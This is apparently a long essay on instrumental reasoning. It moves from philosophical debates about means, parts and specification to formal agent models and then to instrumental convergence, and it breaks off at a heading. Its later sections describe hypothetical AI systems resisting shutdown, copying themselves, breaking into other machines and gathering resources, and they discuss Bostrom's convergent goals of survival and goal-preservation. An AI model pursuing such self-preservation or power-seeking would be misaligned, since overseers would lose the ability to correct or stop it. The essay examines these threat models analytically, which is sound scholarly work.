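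Describing every such step as choosing a means causes trouble when something goes wrong. Suppose Maya rings a friend and says only that she chose the wrong means last night. The friend can't tell what advice to give. If the bus was late, Maya needs a better timetable. If she went home at the interval because she thought the concert was over, she needed to know that there was a second half. If she went to the orchestra and hardly spoke to her father, she should think about what she wanted from the evening. Telling her to find a more reliable method would help only with the bus.

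A defender of the broad sense can reply that there are causal, constitutive and specifying means, and that different advice applies to each. This usage is acceptable, but it only renames the distinctions. Robert Audi finds the term "constitutive means" unhelpful because it hides the difference between a part and a cause, though Bratman applied it to the jump shot without confusion. The broad sense causes trouble when an argument starts with it and ends with the narrow one. For example, someone might argue that listening is a means to hearing a concert, and that a sensible person takes the least tiring means that works, so Maya should look for a less tiring substitute for listening. The first premise is true only in the broad sense, and the second is plausible only in the narrow one.

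### Order in every action

Vogler and Michael Thompson, another philosopher influenced by Anscombe, hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the calculative view of action. Vogler thinks instrumentalism contains an insight that philosophers have missed by looking for it in the mind's beliefs and desires. She takes the logician Gottlob Frege as her model. On one reading, Frege found the laws of logic in relations between abstract objects, not in how people think. Vogler likewise looks for the logic of practical reasons in actions.

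Vogler allows that a few actions, perhaps including blinking, may have no smaller actions as parts, but nearly everything we care about is more like making a salad, where each step leads to the finished dish or is part of making it.

She then argues that this order is more basic than anything else that guides action. A cook can make a salad in the right order without any view about how salads fit into a good life, but such a view can guide her cooking only if she is doing something that has steps. Vogler concludes that only calculative reasons bind everyone, so a poisoner whose steps are all in order need not be irrational, however wicked he is.

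Thompson begins with how people explain what they are doing. "I'm chopping the nuts because I'm making a salad" explains one action by a larger one already under way, without mentioning a desire. Thompson calls this naive rationalization. He imagines a society where people give only such explanations. They would have trouble describing steps they hadn't reached yet. A cook who was going to add the dressing later would have to say both that she was adding it, because she was making a salad, and that she wasn't. To avoid this, people would learn to say "I'm going to add it", "I intend to" or "I want to", depending on how far along they were. Thompson concludes that these phrases describe how far an action has progressed, not mental states that cause it. On his account, when Maya intends on Monday to go to the concert, she is at the planning stage of going.

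The calculative view explains why "in order to" fits so many cases without requiring a separate desire for every bar of the finale. But on this view the parts of an action are still distinct from its causes, and the view does little to explain specification. "I'm listening to the trio because I'm going to a concert" is a good naive rationalization, but Maya could have given an equally good one for listening to the orchestra, so it doesn't explain why she preferred the trio.

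Sylvan makes the converse point against philosophers who think all practical reasoning is specification. Wanting to reach the denouement of a story is not a more specific way of wanting to enjoy the story. Sylvan credits Vogler with seeing that practical reasoning needs an ordered structure. So neither order nor specification can replace the other.

Vogler's claim that the other reasons are optional does not follow from the means-end structure of action alone. A sentence must be reasonably grammatical to be true, and it can be grammatical without being true, but it doesn't follow that truth is optional for someone making an assertion. Anscombe thought that an action as a whole must have some point, such as pleasure or health, for us to understand it as an action, and she did not treat this point as one more step. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard can accept that actions have a means-end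 structure and still insist that a person must also act on principles that are universal in form. Vogler needs a further argument to show that either of them is wrong.

### Raz's myth

Instrumentalists think that means-end rationality is all there is to practical rationality, while Raz thinks that means-end rationality does not exist as a separate thing. In his view, philosophers have confused the reasons for taking a step with the malfunction of someone like the woman who never intends to make an offer for her car, though the two have little to do with each other.

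Raz argues that even this malfunction is not specific to means. Suppose a teacher cares about teaching well and believes detailed comments on essays are essential to it, but is too self-indulgent to write any. Another teacher believes he ought to care about teaching well, but is too self-indulgent to do so. Only the first fails to take a means, yet Raz thinks both fail by the same standard. Chronic dithering can likewise stop a person from adopting an end or pursuing one. Raz concludes that thinking about means differs in content from thinking about ends, but that the same standards apply to both.

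Raz also explains why the myth is attractive. Other animals pursue goals without being able to reason about which goals to have, so people are tempted to think that reasoning about means is a simpler ability they share with other animals, and that humans merely add further abilities to it. He replies that the greater abilities transform the simpler ones, so that people deliberate even about whether, when and how to eat.

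Several philosophers have tried to show that there is something wrong with means-end incoherence as such. Way points to wasted effort, since someone who intends an end without intending the means still monitors her progress towards it. This waste is real but often small, and it can be outweighed, so it is not clear that it explains why incoherence always seems to be a mistake. Bratman appeals to the value of governing oneself. Alex Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to treat an incoherent combination of attitudes as off-limits when deliberating.

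Raz would resist all three proposals because he denies that people have a reason to avoid even contradictory beliefs as such. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. Giving up all the beliefs involved might mean losing several true ones, which is why nobody abandons the ordinary principles that generate the logical paradoxes.

A smoker who believes that he should stop is a more awkward case for Raz. Out of habit he intends to have a cigarette. He knows that he must light it, but he neither forms the intention to light it nor drops his plan to smoke. Raz describes instrumental irrationality as a failure to respond properly to the reasons one sees. But the smoker sees better reasons *not* to light up, and he isn't lighting up. Raz can say that the smoker is in a kind of paralysis, willing neither to give up his end nor to pursue it. This seems right, but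 we recognize the paralysis by the fact that he intends the end and not the means. Instrumental irrationality may be easy to recognize even though it has several causes, none of them peculiar to it.

Raz's argument also does not undermine the distinction between parts and means, since he relies on that distinction when he says that flicking a switch is, in the circumstances, a constituent of turning on the light.

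### Sylvan's eclipse

Sylvan goes further and argues that people could reason well without any instrumental reasoning. Suppose someone is building a toy house out of blocks for fun. Laying a block is part of building the house, and buying the blocks is a precondition for it. Sylvan thinks everything the builder does is either a part or a precondition, so none of it is a means.

Sylvan replaces means-end relations with acting for the sake of values. On this view, a rational person's values, such as equality or truth, are at the top of her practical thinking, and she intends to do things for their sake. For example, someone who values equality and liberty might intend to treat other people as democratic equals. Her more specific intentions concern the parts and preconditions of doing this. What philosophers call means-end coherence then consists in carrying her values through to her particular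 actions. "For the sake of" is also more general than "in order to". It covers going to the fridge to get some milk, but also acting for a friend's sake, which need not aim to produce anything. Sylvan prefers the more general explanation, just as a physicist explains the movement of a kicked ball by a law that covers every kind of force.

Sylvan also thinks there is something wrong with treating one's own actions as mere means. Eating each bite of a sandwich as a means to finishing it is very different from eating each bite as part of eating the sandwich, and much less enjoyable. People who do factory work only for the pay may have to manipulate themselves into doing something they see no value in. Sylvan concludes that a genuine requirement of rationality would not demand this sort of alienation.

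Someone might reply that the means are objects, not actions. Sylvan answers that using a toaster to make toast involves no special kind of rationality, because it is one case of treating a thing in the way that suits it, as is envying the enviable.

Fehige's toothache example shows that this leaves out causation. Taking the aspirin causes the man's relief. It is not part of being free of pain, nor does it put him in a position to do something else that would relieve the pain. Both he and his neighbour may believe that aspirin is suitable for pain, but only he has a reason to take one now, because only he has a toothache. Sylvan can truly say that the man takes the aspirin for the sake of relief, but the man does so only because he expects it to cause relief. His causal belief therefore still plays the role it had in the instrumental account.

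He is also unlikely to feel alienated when he swallows it. Sylvan allows that people usually have other motives alongside instrumental ones, which can make the alienation hard to see. But the factory worker may feel alienated because he is bored or has no say in what he makes, so his instrumental motive may not be the cause. Sylvan adds that a small action is not alienating when it shares in the value of a larger project. Maya's bus ride shares in the value of the concert only as long as it gets her there, and people mean this dependence when they call the ride instrumental.

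Another of Sylvan's arguments starts from the claim that being rational always makes an attitude better in at least one respect. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, once a person has achieved her end, having taken an effective means to it adds no further value. So taking effective means does not make an attitude rational. The argument works only if rationality improves every attitude that has it, and Raz gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks the ability to act rationally is valuable, but using it effectively does not guarantee a valuable result. For example, Carla's campaign against Ralph may be no better for being competent.

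The comparison with physics also has a limit. One law may cover every force on the ball, but someone who wants to keep it from rolling away needs to know whether children are kicking it or the field slopes.

### When everything is called a means

Suppose Maya agrees to call everything she does a means. An aunt then sends her two hundred pounds. The money helps her get to the hall, because she can now take a taxi if the bus fails, and any equally comfortable ride that arrives at the same time will do. The money does not help her hear the slow movement once she is in her seat. If she paid someone to listen and describe it to her afterwards, she would not have heard it herself.

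The money lets her afford more concerts, but she still has to decide which of them would be the evening she was hoping for. Unlike choosing the taxi, this decision changes what will count as success on Friday. It also requires knowing what she and her father enjoy, whereas choosing the taxi requires knowing about traffic and fares.

On Sunday Maya could use what is left to hire a professional violist to take her place in the quartet. The finale would probably go better, but she would be sitting on the sofa instead of playing.

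## What do formal models of agents capture, and what do they leave out?

Maya can decide what to do with her aunt's money without being able to say how she decides, but someone programming a machine to make such decisions has to write down what the machine can do, what may happen as a result and which results are better. Researchers have several standard ways of doing this, and nearly all can model the choice of a bus. The choice of a concert is harder to model, and in many systems the programmer has in effect made it before the program starts.

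### Expected utility and Markov decision processes

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or histories to represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. If the agent does not know what an action will lead to, she can multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an action a with possible outcomes o, the expected utility is

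EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o).

Suppose hearing the concert is worth 1 to Maya and missing it is worth 0. If the bus gets her there in time with a probability of 0.8, taking it has an expected utility of 0.8. A taxi would get her there in time with a probability of 0.95, but if the fare costs her the equivalent of 0.2, taking it has an expected utility of 0.75. On these numbers, she should take the bus.

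A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends this to a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a start state s₀, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns an action to every state. Its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards:

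V^π(s₀) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

"Markov" means that the transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. MDPs are the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from the rewards it receives. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a background assumption of the field, the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing expected total reward.

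An MDP gives a clear account of instrumental value. Suppose only reaching the hall brings a reward, of 1, the bus comes with probability 0.8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The bus stop then has a value of 0.8, and home, one step earlier, has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The stop brings no reward itself, so all its value comes from the chance of reaching the hall, and that value falls to zero if the company cancels the service.

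A programmer can also represent the parts of an end, for instance by giving a reward of 0.25 for each of a quartet's four movements. If the fire alarm goes off after the first, the agent has still earned 0.25. But the numbers don't show why the programmer put a reward in a particular place. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards can define the task or serve as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it faster. A programmer might therefore give 0.25 for reaching the bus stop, just to speed up learning. Nothing in the rewards would then show that the stop was only a means while the slow movement was part of the end. If the agent could collect the reward repeatedly, it might keep going back to the stop.

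### Classical planning and task networks

Classical planning starts from a goal. In the version called STRIPS, a program describes the world as a list of facts and each action by the facts it requires, makes true and makes false. For example, taking the bus requires Maya to be at the stop with a ticket, and afterwards she is at the hall and no longer at the stop. The program looks for an action that would make the goal true, treats that action's requirements as further goals, and continues until it reaches facts that are already true. Any executable sequence of actions that ends with the goal true is a valid plan.

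This is nearly pure means-end reasoning, and it leaves no room for specification. If the goal is that Maya has heard a concert with her father on Friday, the orchestra, the trio or the school recital would achieve it. The program will return whichever its search reaches first, as if Maya had bought the first tickets on the website. The programmer would have to write a quiet evening into the goal to ensure one.

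Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from a task instead. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives the example of a trip to Las Vegas, which consists of going there, seeing a show, getting rich and going home. The program has a library of *methods* that each break a task into smaller ones. One method for going somewhere is to rent a car and drive. The program replaces each task with the steps of some method until only actions it can carry out directly remain. Along the way, procedures called critics check for conflicts, such as spending too much on the car to afford the show.

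Erol and colleagues describe tasks as "ends by themselves". Building a house includes laying a foundation and putting up walls, so someone who buys a house achieves the goal of having one without doing the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal state, because the traveller ends up where he started. The methods also limit how the program may complete a task. A user who doesn't want the program to include teaching someone to drive in a plan to get him to New York can allow the driving method only for people who already have a licence.

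An HTN planner can therefore represent constitutive steps, which a classical planner has to express as changes in the facts. It can also represent specifying steps, since the library might contain two methods for hearing a concert, one for the trio and one for the orchestra. Within the trio method, buying tickets is an instrumental step and listening is a constitutive one. But the planner uses the same construct for all these steps, and the programmer has written every permitted version of the task in advance. The planner can choose between the trio and the orchestra, but it cannot infer that Maya wants an unhurried interval unless a method or constraint already includes that.

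### The 1994 result on expressive power

Erol and colleagues proved that task networks are strictly more expressive than classical planning, meaning that they can represent everything a STRIPS planner can and some things it can't. Researchers had previously argued about whether task networks were just a more efficient way of doing classical planning.

The proof concerns the set of all plans that solve a problem. A STRIPS problem has a finite number of possible states, so a machine with finitely many states can check whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan. Computer scientists call such a set of sequences *regular*. Methods can work like grammar rules that let a phrase contain another phrase of the same kind. Suppose the task is to climb some number of steps and come down the same number. One method is "up, then down", and another is "up, then do this task again, then down". The valid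 plans are then exactly those with some number of ups followed by the same number of downs. If there is no limit on that number, a machine with finitely many states cannot always keep track of it, so no STRIPS problem has exactly this set of plans.

Erol and colleagues get the same answer under three definitions of expressive power. The third concerns how hard it is to tell whether a problem has a solution. A computer can always find out for STRIPS planning, although it may need an enormous amount of memory. No procedure can always do so for unrestricted HTN planning, because a search that has found nothing may have to go on forever. So no program can translate every HTN problem into a STRIPS problem that has a solution exactly when the original does. This difference depends on requiring the planner to follow its methods. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that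 the question becomes decidable if the planner may also insert tasks that no method specifies.

This is some evidence against the view that every task is really a goal state, but it supports less than the house example suggests. A programmer could add "he built it himself" to the list of facts a STRIPS planner tracks and make it part of the goal. This works whenever a finite record of the past is enough. It fails for the staircase only because the number of steps has no limit, which is not true of any staircase a person climbs. The theorem therefore shows that task networks can represent more than STRIPS in principle, but the house example shows only that they represent some ends more naturally.

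### Planning with limited time

HTN planners, as Erol and colleagues describe them, have no measure of how good a plan is. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella, 2002) combines a hierarchy of plans with expected utility, and separates two relations that HTN methods do not distinguish. An abstract action can stand for a sequence of steps, as going to Las Vegas stands for renting a car and driving. It can also cover several more specific actions, as going to a concert covers going to the trio and going to the orchestra.

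The program gives each abstract plan a range of utilities, from its worst version to its best. Suppose the three concerts are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and every restaurant in town is worth between 0.2 and 0.35. Then "concert" has the range 0.4 to 0.9 and "dinner" 0.2 to 0.35. Since the best dinner is worse than the worst concert, the program can discard dinner without comparing restaurants. As it refines "concert", the range narrows. When more planning isn't likely to gain enough to justify the effort, the program stops and adopts the best partial plan it has as its intention.

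This model comes closest to separating the steps that specify an intention from other steps, and it explains why someone might decide to go to a concert before choosing which one. But the range of utilities is wide only because the program has not yet evaluated the particular concerts. It already has a utility function that would assign each of them a number. Boella says that goals are "just inputs to the planner". When Maya compared the two concert programmes, she was partly working out what those numbers should be.

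Bratman and colleagues had already designed an architecture based on his theory of planning, the theory Boella was trying to explain in these terms. A means-end reasoner uses a library of recipes to propose ways to fill in the agent's partial plans. An opportunity analyzer proposes options that come from changes in the world, such as a poster for a concert. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans, but an override lets a conflicting option through if it meets certain conditions. A deliberation process then weighs the remaining options. If Maya already has tickets for the trio, the filter would remove a film on Friday night, but the override might let through an invitation from a friend who is in the country for one day, and Maya would still have to decide whether to accept it.

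The override has to take little computation, because its purpose is to save deliberation. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a recent attempt to fill in this part of the design, Cariani adds that it also has to be imperfect. If it let through only options that the agent would then choose, there would be nothing left to deliberate about. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is good enough in a single respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, Maya can tell at once that her friend rarely visits, without working out how the whole evening would compare with the trio.

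In this architecture, specification happens partly in the means-end reasoner, which proposes the trio, and partly in deliberation, which compares it with the orchestra. Cariani points out that the design is neutral about how deliberation works, and assumes, to be definite, that it calculates expected value. That is a reasonable choice for an engineer, but it leaves unexplained the step in which Maya remembered the queue for drinks and realized what she wanted. That step is either part of deliberation that the model doesn't describe, or it happened before the calculation began.

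### A quiet evening or a lively one

A month later Maya's father is coming to visit again, and she has to choose between a string quartet and a jazz club. She thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that he would prefer a quiet evening and 0.4 that he would prefer a lively one. The utilities are as follows:

| | He prefers quiet (0.6) | He prefers lively (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
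| Quartet | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Jazz club | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |

The quartet's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, and the jazz club's is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58. If Maya can't find out more, she should book the quartet.

She could also ask her father what he wants. If he knows and tells her, she will choose the quartet in the first case and the jazz club in the second, with a utility of 1 either way. Asking therefore raises her expected utility from 0.76 to 1, a gain of 0.24. If the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain, perhaps because the tickets will sell out while she waits for a reply, she should book the quartet now. The gain is smaller if his answer is less reliable. For example, if politeness leads him to name his real preference only four times in five, whichever it is, following his answer gives an expected utility of 0.868, a gain of about 0.11.

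This is a sensible way to treat a preference that Maya doesn't know. But suppose her father has no preference for her to discover. He hasn't thought about the evening, and if he did, he could reasonably come to want either option. Two utility functions then fit him equally well. The first gives the quartet 1 and the jazz club 0.3, and the second gives them 0.4 and 1. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every admissible function and better on at least one. Neither option dominates here, because the quartet is better on the first function and the jazz club on the second.

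The value of asking is now undefined. Maya got 0.24 by subtracting 0.76 from 1, and 0.76 was an average over two possible facts about what her father wanted. If there is no such fact, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 don't apply to anything. She might still think it 60% likely that he would *say* "quiet" if she asked, but she would be predicting a preference he would form in answering. That prediction doesn't give the quartet a value if she never asks.

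Maya could try to keep the numbers by treating them as weights. Perhaps her father cares about both quiet and liveliness, and quiet matters somewhat more to him. The quartet is still worth 0.76 and the jazz club 0.58, so she should choose the same concert under either model. But if she already knows the weights, she would learn nothing by calling her father, so asking is worth nothing instead of 0.24.

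Maya could also choose by a rule that doesn't use probabilities. The quartet has the better worst case, 0.4 against 0.3. It also has the smaller maximum regret, because it could fall at most 0.6 short of the better option, while the jazz club could fall 0.7 short. However, these comparisons assume that a unit on the first function is worth the same as a unit on the second. Doubling every number in the second function would leave the preferences it represents unchanged, but it would raise the quartet's maximum regret to 1.2, and the jazz club would then have the smaller maximum regret. So Maya needs a reason from outside the two functions to put them on a common scale.

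She may still have good reasons to ring her father and ask. He might enjoy choosing, or thinking about it might lead him to want something definite. But these are reasons for helping him to specify his end.

### Ends that remain indeterminate

Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) that people typically pursue ends over long periods, and that these ends leave partly open what would count as achieving them. Someone writing a book, for instance, has not settled in advance exactly how good it must be or how long it may take. Tenenbaum therefore thinks that theories built on momentary choices between sharply defined outcomes misdescribe most of what people do.

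Tenenbaum's alternative starts from the pursuit of an end rather than from a preference or an intention. Brunero summarizes its main principles in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. A person reasons from pursuing an end to pursuing means that are together sufficient for it or merely contribute to it. The pursuit can have gaps. Someone baking a cake may turn on the oven, check on the cat, whip the eggs and listen to the radio, and she is baking a cake the whole time.

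Suppose Maya wants to be able to play a difficult quartet by the summer. One evening's practice makes no audible difference, and on any given evening she would rather watch television. If she follows this preference every evening, she will never learn the piece. Yet it is hard to say on which evening she went wrong, because skipping practice on that evening alone would have done no harm. Tenenbaum accepts that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Hedden, who accepts only norms for single moments, has to deny this.

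A defender of utility functions could correctly reply that Maya should compare whole seasons of practice, since a utility function over histories can give a lower number to a spring spent in front of the television. This blocks the argument that she should skip every evening. But if each evening's practice brings a little less than the one before, the function will imply that she should stop after some exact number of evenings, perhaps 143. Her wish to be good enough by the summer gives her no reason to choose 143 over 142. The defender can call this precision harmless, like giving someone's height to the nearest millimetre. That seems fair when neighbouring numbers lead to much the same life. It is less convincing in the case of the jazz club, where different evenings come out best under two equally good representations of her father.

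Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory applies too late, only once someone has begun pursuing an end. A swimmer may have decided to race tomorrow and know that she must register within the next few minutes, yet not intend to register. She already seems irrational, although she has done nothing yet to pursue the race. Tenenbaum could answer that her pursuit began when she formed the intention, starting with a gap in which she does nothing toward the race. Brunero replies that if she never does anything toward it, there are no actions for the gap to fall between. This is a good reason to keep intentions in the theory alongside pursuits, as Bratman does. The objection doesn't affect Tenenbaum's claim that ends are often indeterminate, since someone can intend to write a good book without having settled how good.

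### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Even when a designer knows exactly what she wants, she may be unable to express it as a reward. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. Alice might want Bob to follow any policy from an acceptable set, or she might rank either policies or sequences of states and actions from better to worse. For each of these three kinds of task, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function can express what Alice wants.

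In one of their examples, suppose Maya visits two halls in turn, and a program books her seats. She wants it to choose the stalls at one hall and the balcony at the other, but she doesn't mind which way round. Two policies are therefore acceptable: stalls then balcony, and balcony then stalls. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then the stalls and the balcony must both be optimal choices at each hall. But the reward at the second hall can't depend on what the program chose at the first, so choosing the stalls at both halls is also optimal, which Maya wanted to rule out.

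This obstacle depends partly on how the designer describes the state. If the state at the second hall includes where Maya sat at the first, the reward can depend on it and the problem disappears. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a follow-up study by Abel and others resolved a counterexample by enriching the state in this way. It also argues that another of the original counterexamples is too demanding because it requires a preference between two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Both replies seem good, but richer states shift the difficulty to the designer, who now has to know which parts of the past matter. Before Maya remembered the queue for drinks, she would not have thought to record whether there had been one.

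Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks even among randomly generated ones. In small random environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express some of the sets but not all. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express certain orderings of policies.

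They also show that a Markov reward can sometimes express a task in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. This matters for general intentions. A person can intend to give her father a good evening in whatever town they are in, and work out what that involves when they get there. A designer who must fix one reward function in advance may not be able to convey such a task, even if she could express it separately for each town.

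Abel and colleagues treat reward as a way of conveying a task, not as a definition of what a task is. In their setup Alice, who sets the task, already knows which policies are acceptable. The results therefore concern what happens after she has specified her end, and they would apply equally if she had specified it badly.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

If Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, one response is to let utility functions depend on the whole history of what an agent does and observes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that this makes it too easy to describe an agent as maximizing utility. Any behaviour maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 to every other history. Katja Grace (2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the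 ground, which is a perfect maximizer by this standard.

Shah's point is consistent with Abel and colleagues' result, because it is about fitting a function to one pattern of behaviour after the fact. A Markov reward can also make a single policy optimal, by giving 1 for the action the policy chooses in each state and 0 for any other. The tasks that Markov rewards can't express are more demanding, because they require certain policies to be best while ruling out others that mix the same choices.

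We can predict very little from the claim that an agent maximizes utility unless we also assume something about what the agent cares about. Suppose Maya pays a pound to swap her seat in the stalls for one in the balcony, another pound to swap that for a box, and a third to swap the box for her original seat. If her utility depends only on where she sits and how much money she has, these trades make no sense, because she ends up in the same seat with three pounds less. If it can also depend on her history of trades, she may like swapping seats. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accordingly accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

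This also means that an instrumentalist cannot show that Maya's Sundays are instrumental by pointing out that playing in the quartet maximizes her utility. A utility function over histories can give a high number to those in which Maya plays, but the number only represents her preference for them. Utility is not a further product, like warmth, that she plays to obtain, so the function is compatible with her valuing playing for its own sake.

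The freedom that makes Shah's construction trivial is still useful when we have independent evidence about what someone values. If Maya turns down a recording and a paid substitute, and says she wants to play, we have good reason to use a function that depends on who is playing. But a function built from her choices alone doesn't explain them.

### A causal test for instrumental goals

Another approach is to find the reasons for a choice by asking what would change it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to define which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason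 to water them, so she intends their growth.

Their formal version uses a causal diagram in which the agent's decision affects various outcomes, some of which affect its utility. Let π be the policy the agent follows. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes Y and there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would have been under π],

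and no smaller set would do. The last condition keeps out side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would give him no reason to change his plan, so he does not intend to destroy it. This matches Bratman's verdict on the runner who foresees that a marathon will wear down his sneakers.

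By this test, Maya takes the bus with the intention of getting to the hall. Leaving out the fare, taking the bus is worth 0.8. Staying on the sofa would be worth the same if she still got to the hall whenever the bus would have got her there. The definition also covers a choice made for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, as when she takes a slow bus partly to get to the hall and partly to talk to her father.

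Ward and colleagues intend their definition of intention to capture instrumental goals. In their example, a robot that has to fetch coffee acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could leave it out of its plan. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If there is such a path, the agent would intend the outcome under some choices of probabilities and utilities, but not necessarily all. So a diagram in which staying switched on leads to coffee doesn't show that a particular robot will resist being switched off.

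An arrow in such a diagram can also stand for two different relations. We could draw one from hearing the slow movement to hearing the concert, and another from there to Maya's utility. The test would then treat hearing the slow movement the same way as reaching the hall, although one is part of the concert and the other is a means to it. This may not matter for predicting what a robot will do, but it matters more if someone then looks for a substitute for either one.

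The test works better for Maya's own quartet. If a loudspeaker were guaranteed to produce the sound of the finale on Sunday whether or not she played, she would still rather play than stay at home, so producing the sound is not by itself the reason she plays. To represent this, a modeller has to draw the diagram so that her utility depends directly on her playing. The definition then separates an activity valued for its own sake from the results it produces. But the modeller can't use the definition to decide whether to draw the diagram that way, because the utilities are part of the model from the start.

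Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition based only on behaviour: an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when an experimenter guarantees that outcome. They apply this to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end, so getting the coin was not, at least by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin.

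However, behaviour can also change for other reasons. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him. It is much more likely that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Telling an agent that an outcome is guaranteed also gives it new information, and the test works only if we can separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of that information.

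### Choosing means and ends together

In Bratman's theory, Maya settles on an end and then works out the means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, objects that reinforcement learning suggests a different picture. An agent with a model of its environment can simulate several series of actions, estimate how well each would turn out, and choose among them. The abstract proposes that planning is simulating the outcomes of future decisions. If so, planning is a form of deliberation, it need not wait until deliberation has produced an intention, and the agent selects means and ends at the same time.

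The evidence comes from experiments in which people make two choices in a row. The first choice affects how likely they are to get each set of options in the second. People's first choices respond to these probabilities and to how good the later options have become, as we would expect if they were simulating both stages. Similarly, Maya might imagine the whole evening at the large hall, including a long bus ride home, and decide against the orchestra partly because of the ride.

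This is a fair criticism of any theory on which people never think about means until they have chosen an end. Boella had already argued in 2002 that an agent has to examine the means to a goal before the goal becomes an intention. But Bratman's account can allow for this. Even if Maya compared bus routes before she chose the trio, she can settle on the trio while leaving the route open. She then stops comparing concerts, and her father can book his train. A simulation doesn't make this commitment by itself, since it can always be run again with slightly different estimates. Boella's model needs a separate component to determine when to stop planning, and an agent that plans by simulation would need one too.

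The experiments also give participants rewards, so they don't have to work out what a good second stage would be. When Maya imagines the evening at the large hall, she can predict the queue for drinks fairly accurately, but she also has to decide how much the queue matters before she can use the simulation to evaluate the evening.

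## What does the instrumental convergence argument assume about how agents reason?

Maya's aunt could send her money without knowing how she meant to spend it, because money helps with almost anything a person might want to do. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) used the same kind of observation to argue for a more worrying conclusion, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. For example, he argued that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains why the robot would seek resources. It needs computing power to run its algorithms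 and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will develop subgoals of acquiring more of both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. With its steps separated, the argument runs as follows:

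1. An agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, each of the five would make the agent more likely to achieve its goal.
3. An intelligent agent will usually notice this, and so will see an instrumental reason to pursue them.
4. It will usually act on that reason.
5. Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue these five things, even though their final goals differ.

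Something can help an agent even if the agent never reasons about it. Money would help Maya hear more concerts even if she never thought of spending it that way. An agent reasons instrumentally when it notices that something would help and pursues it for that reason. Bostrom largely builds this step into his definition of "intelligence", by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is reasonable, since he wants to predict what powerful systems would do and can leave open whether they would be rational in some richer sense. But a machine could be very good at conversation without being intelligent in his sense, and even a superb means-ends reasoner may care about other things that affect what it does.

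The five are means in the narrow sense, like Maya's bus. The robot could get its money and still lose at chess, and it has no use for more money once it has all the books and tutors that could improve its game. Bostrom accepts that their value depends on circumstances. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He also thinks "drive" is a misleading word. Most people in modern societies have reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

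### From what would help to what agents will do

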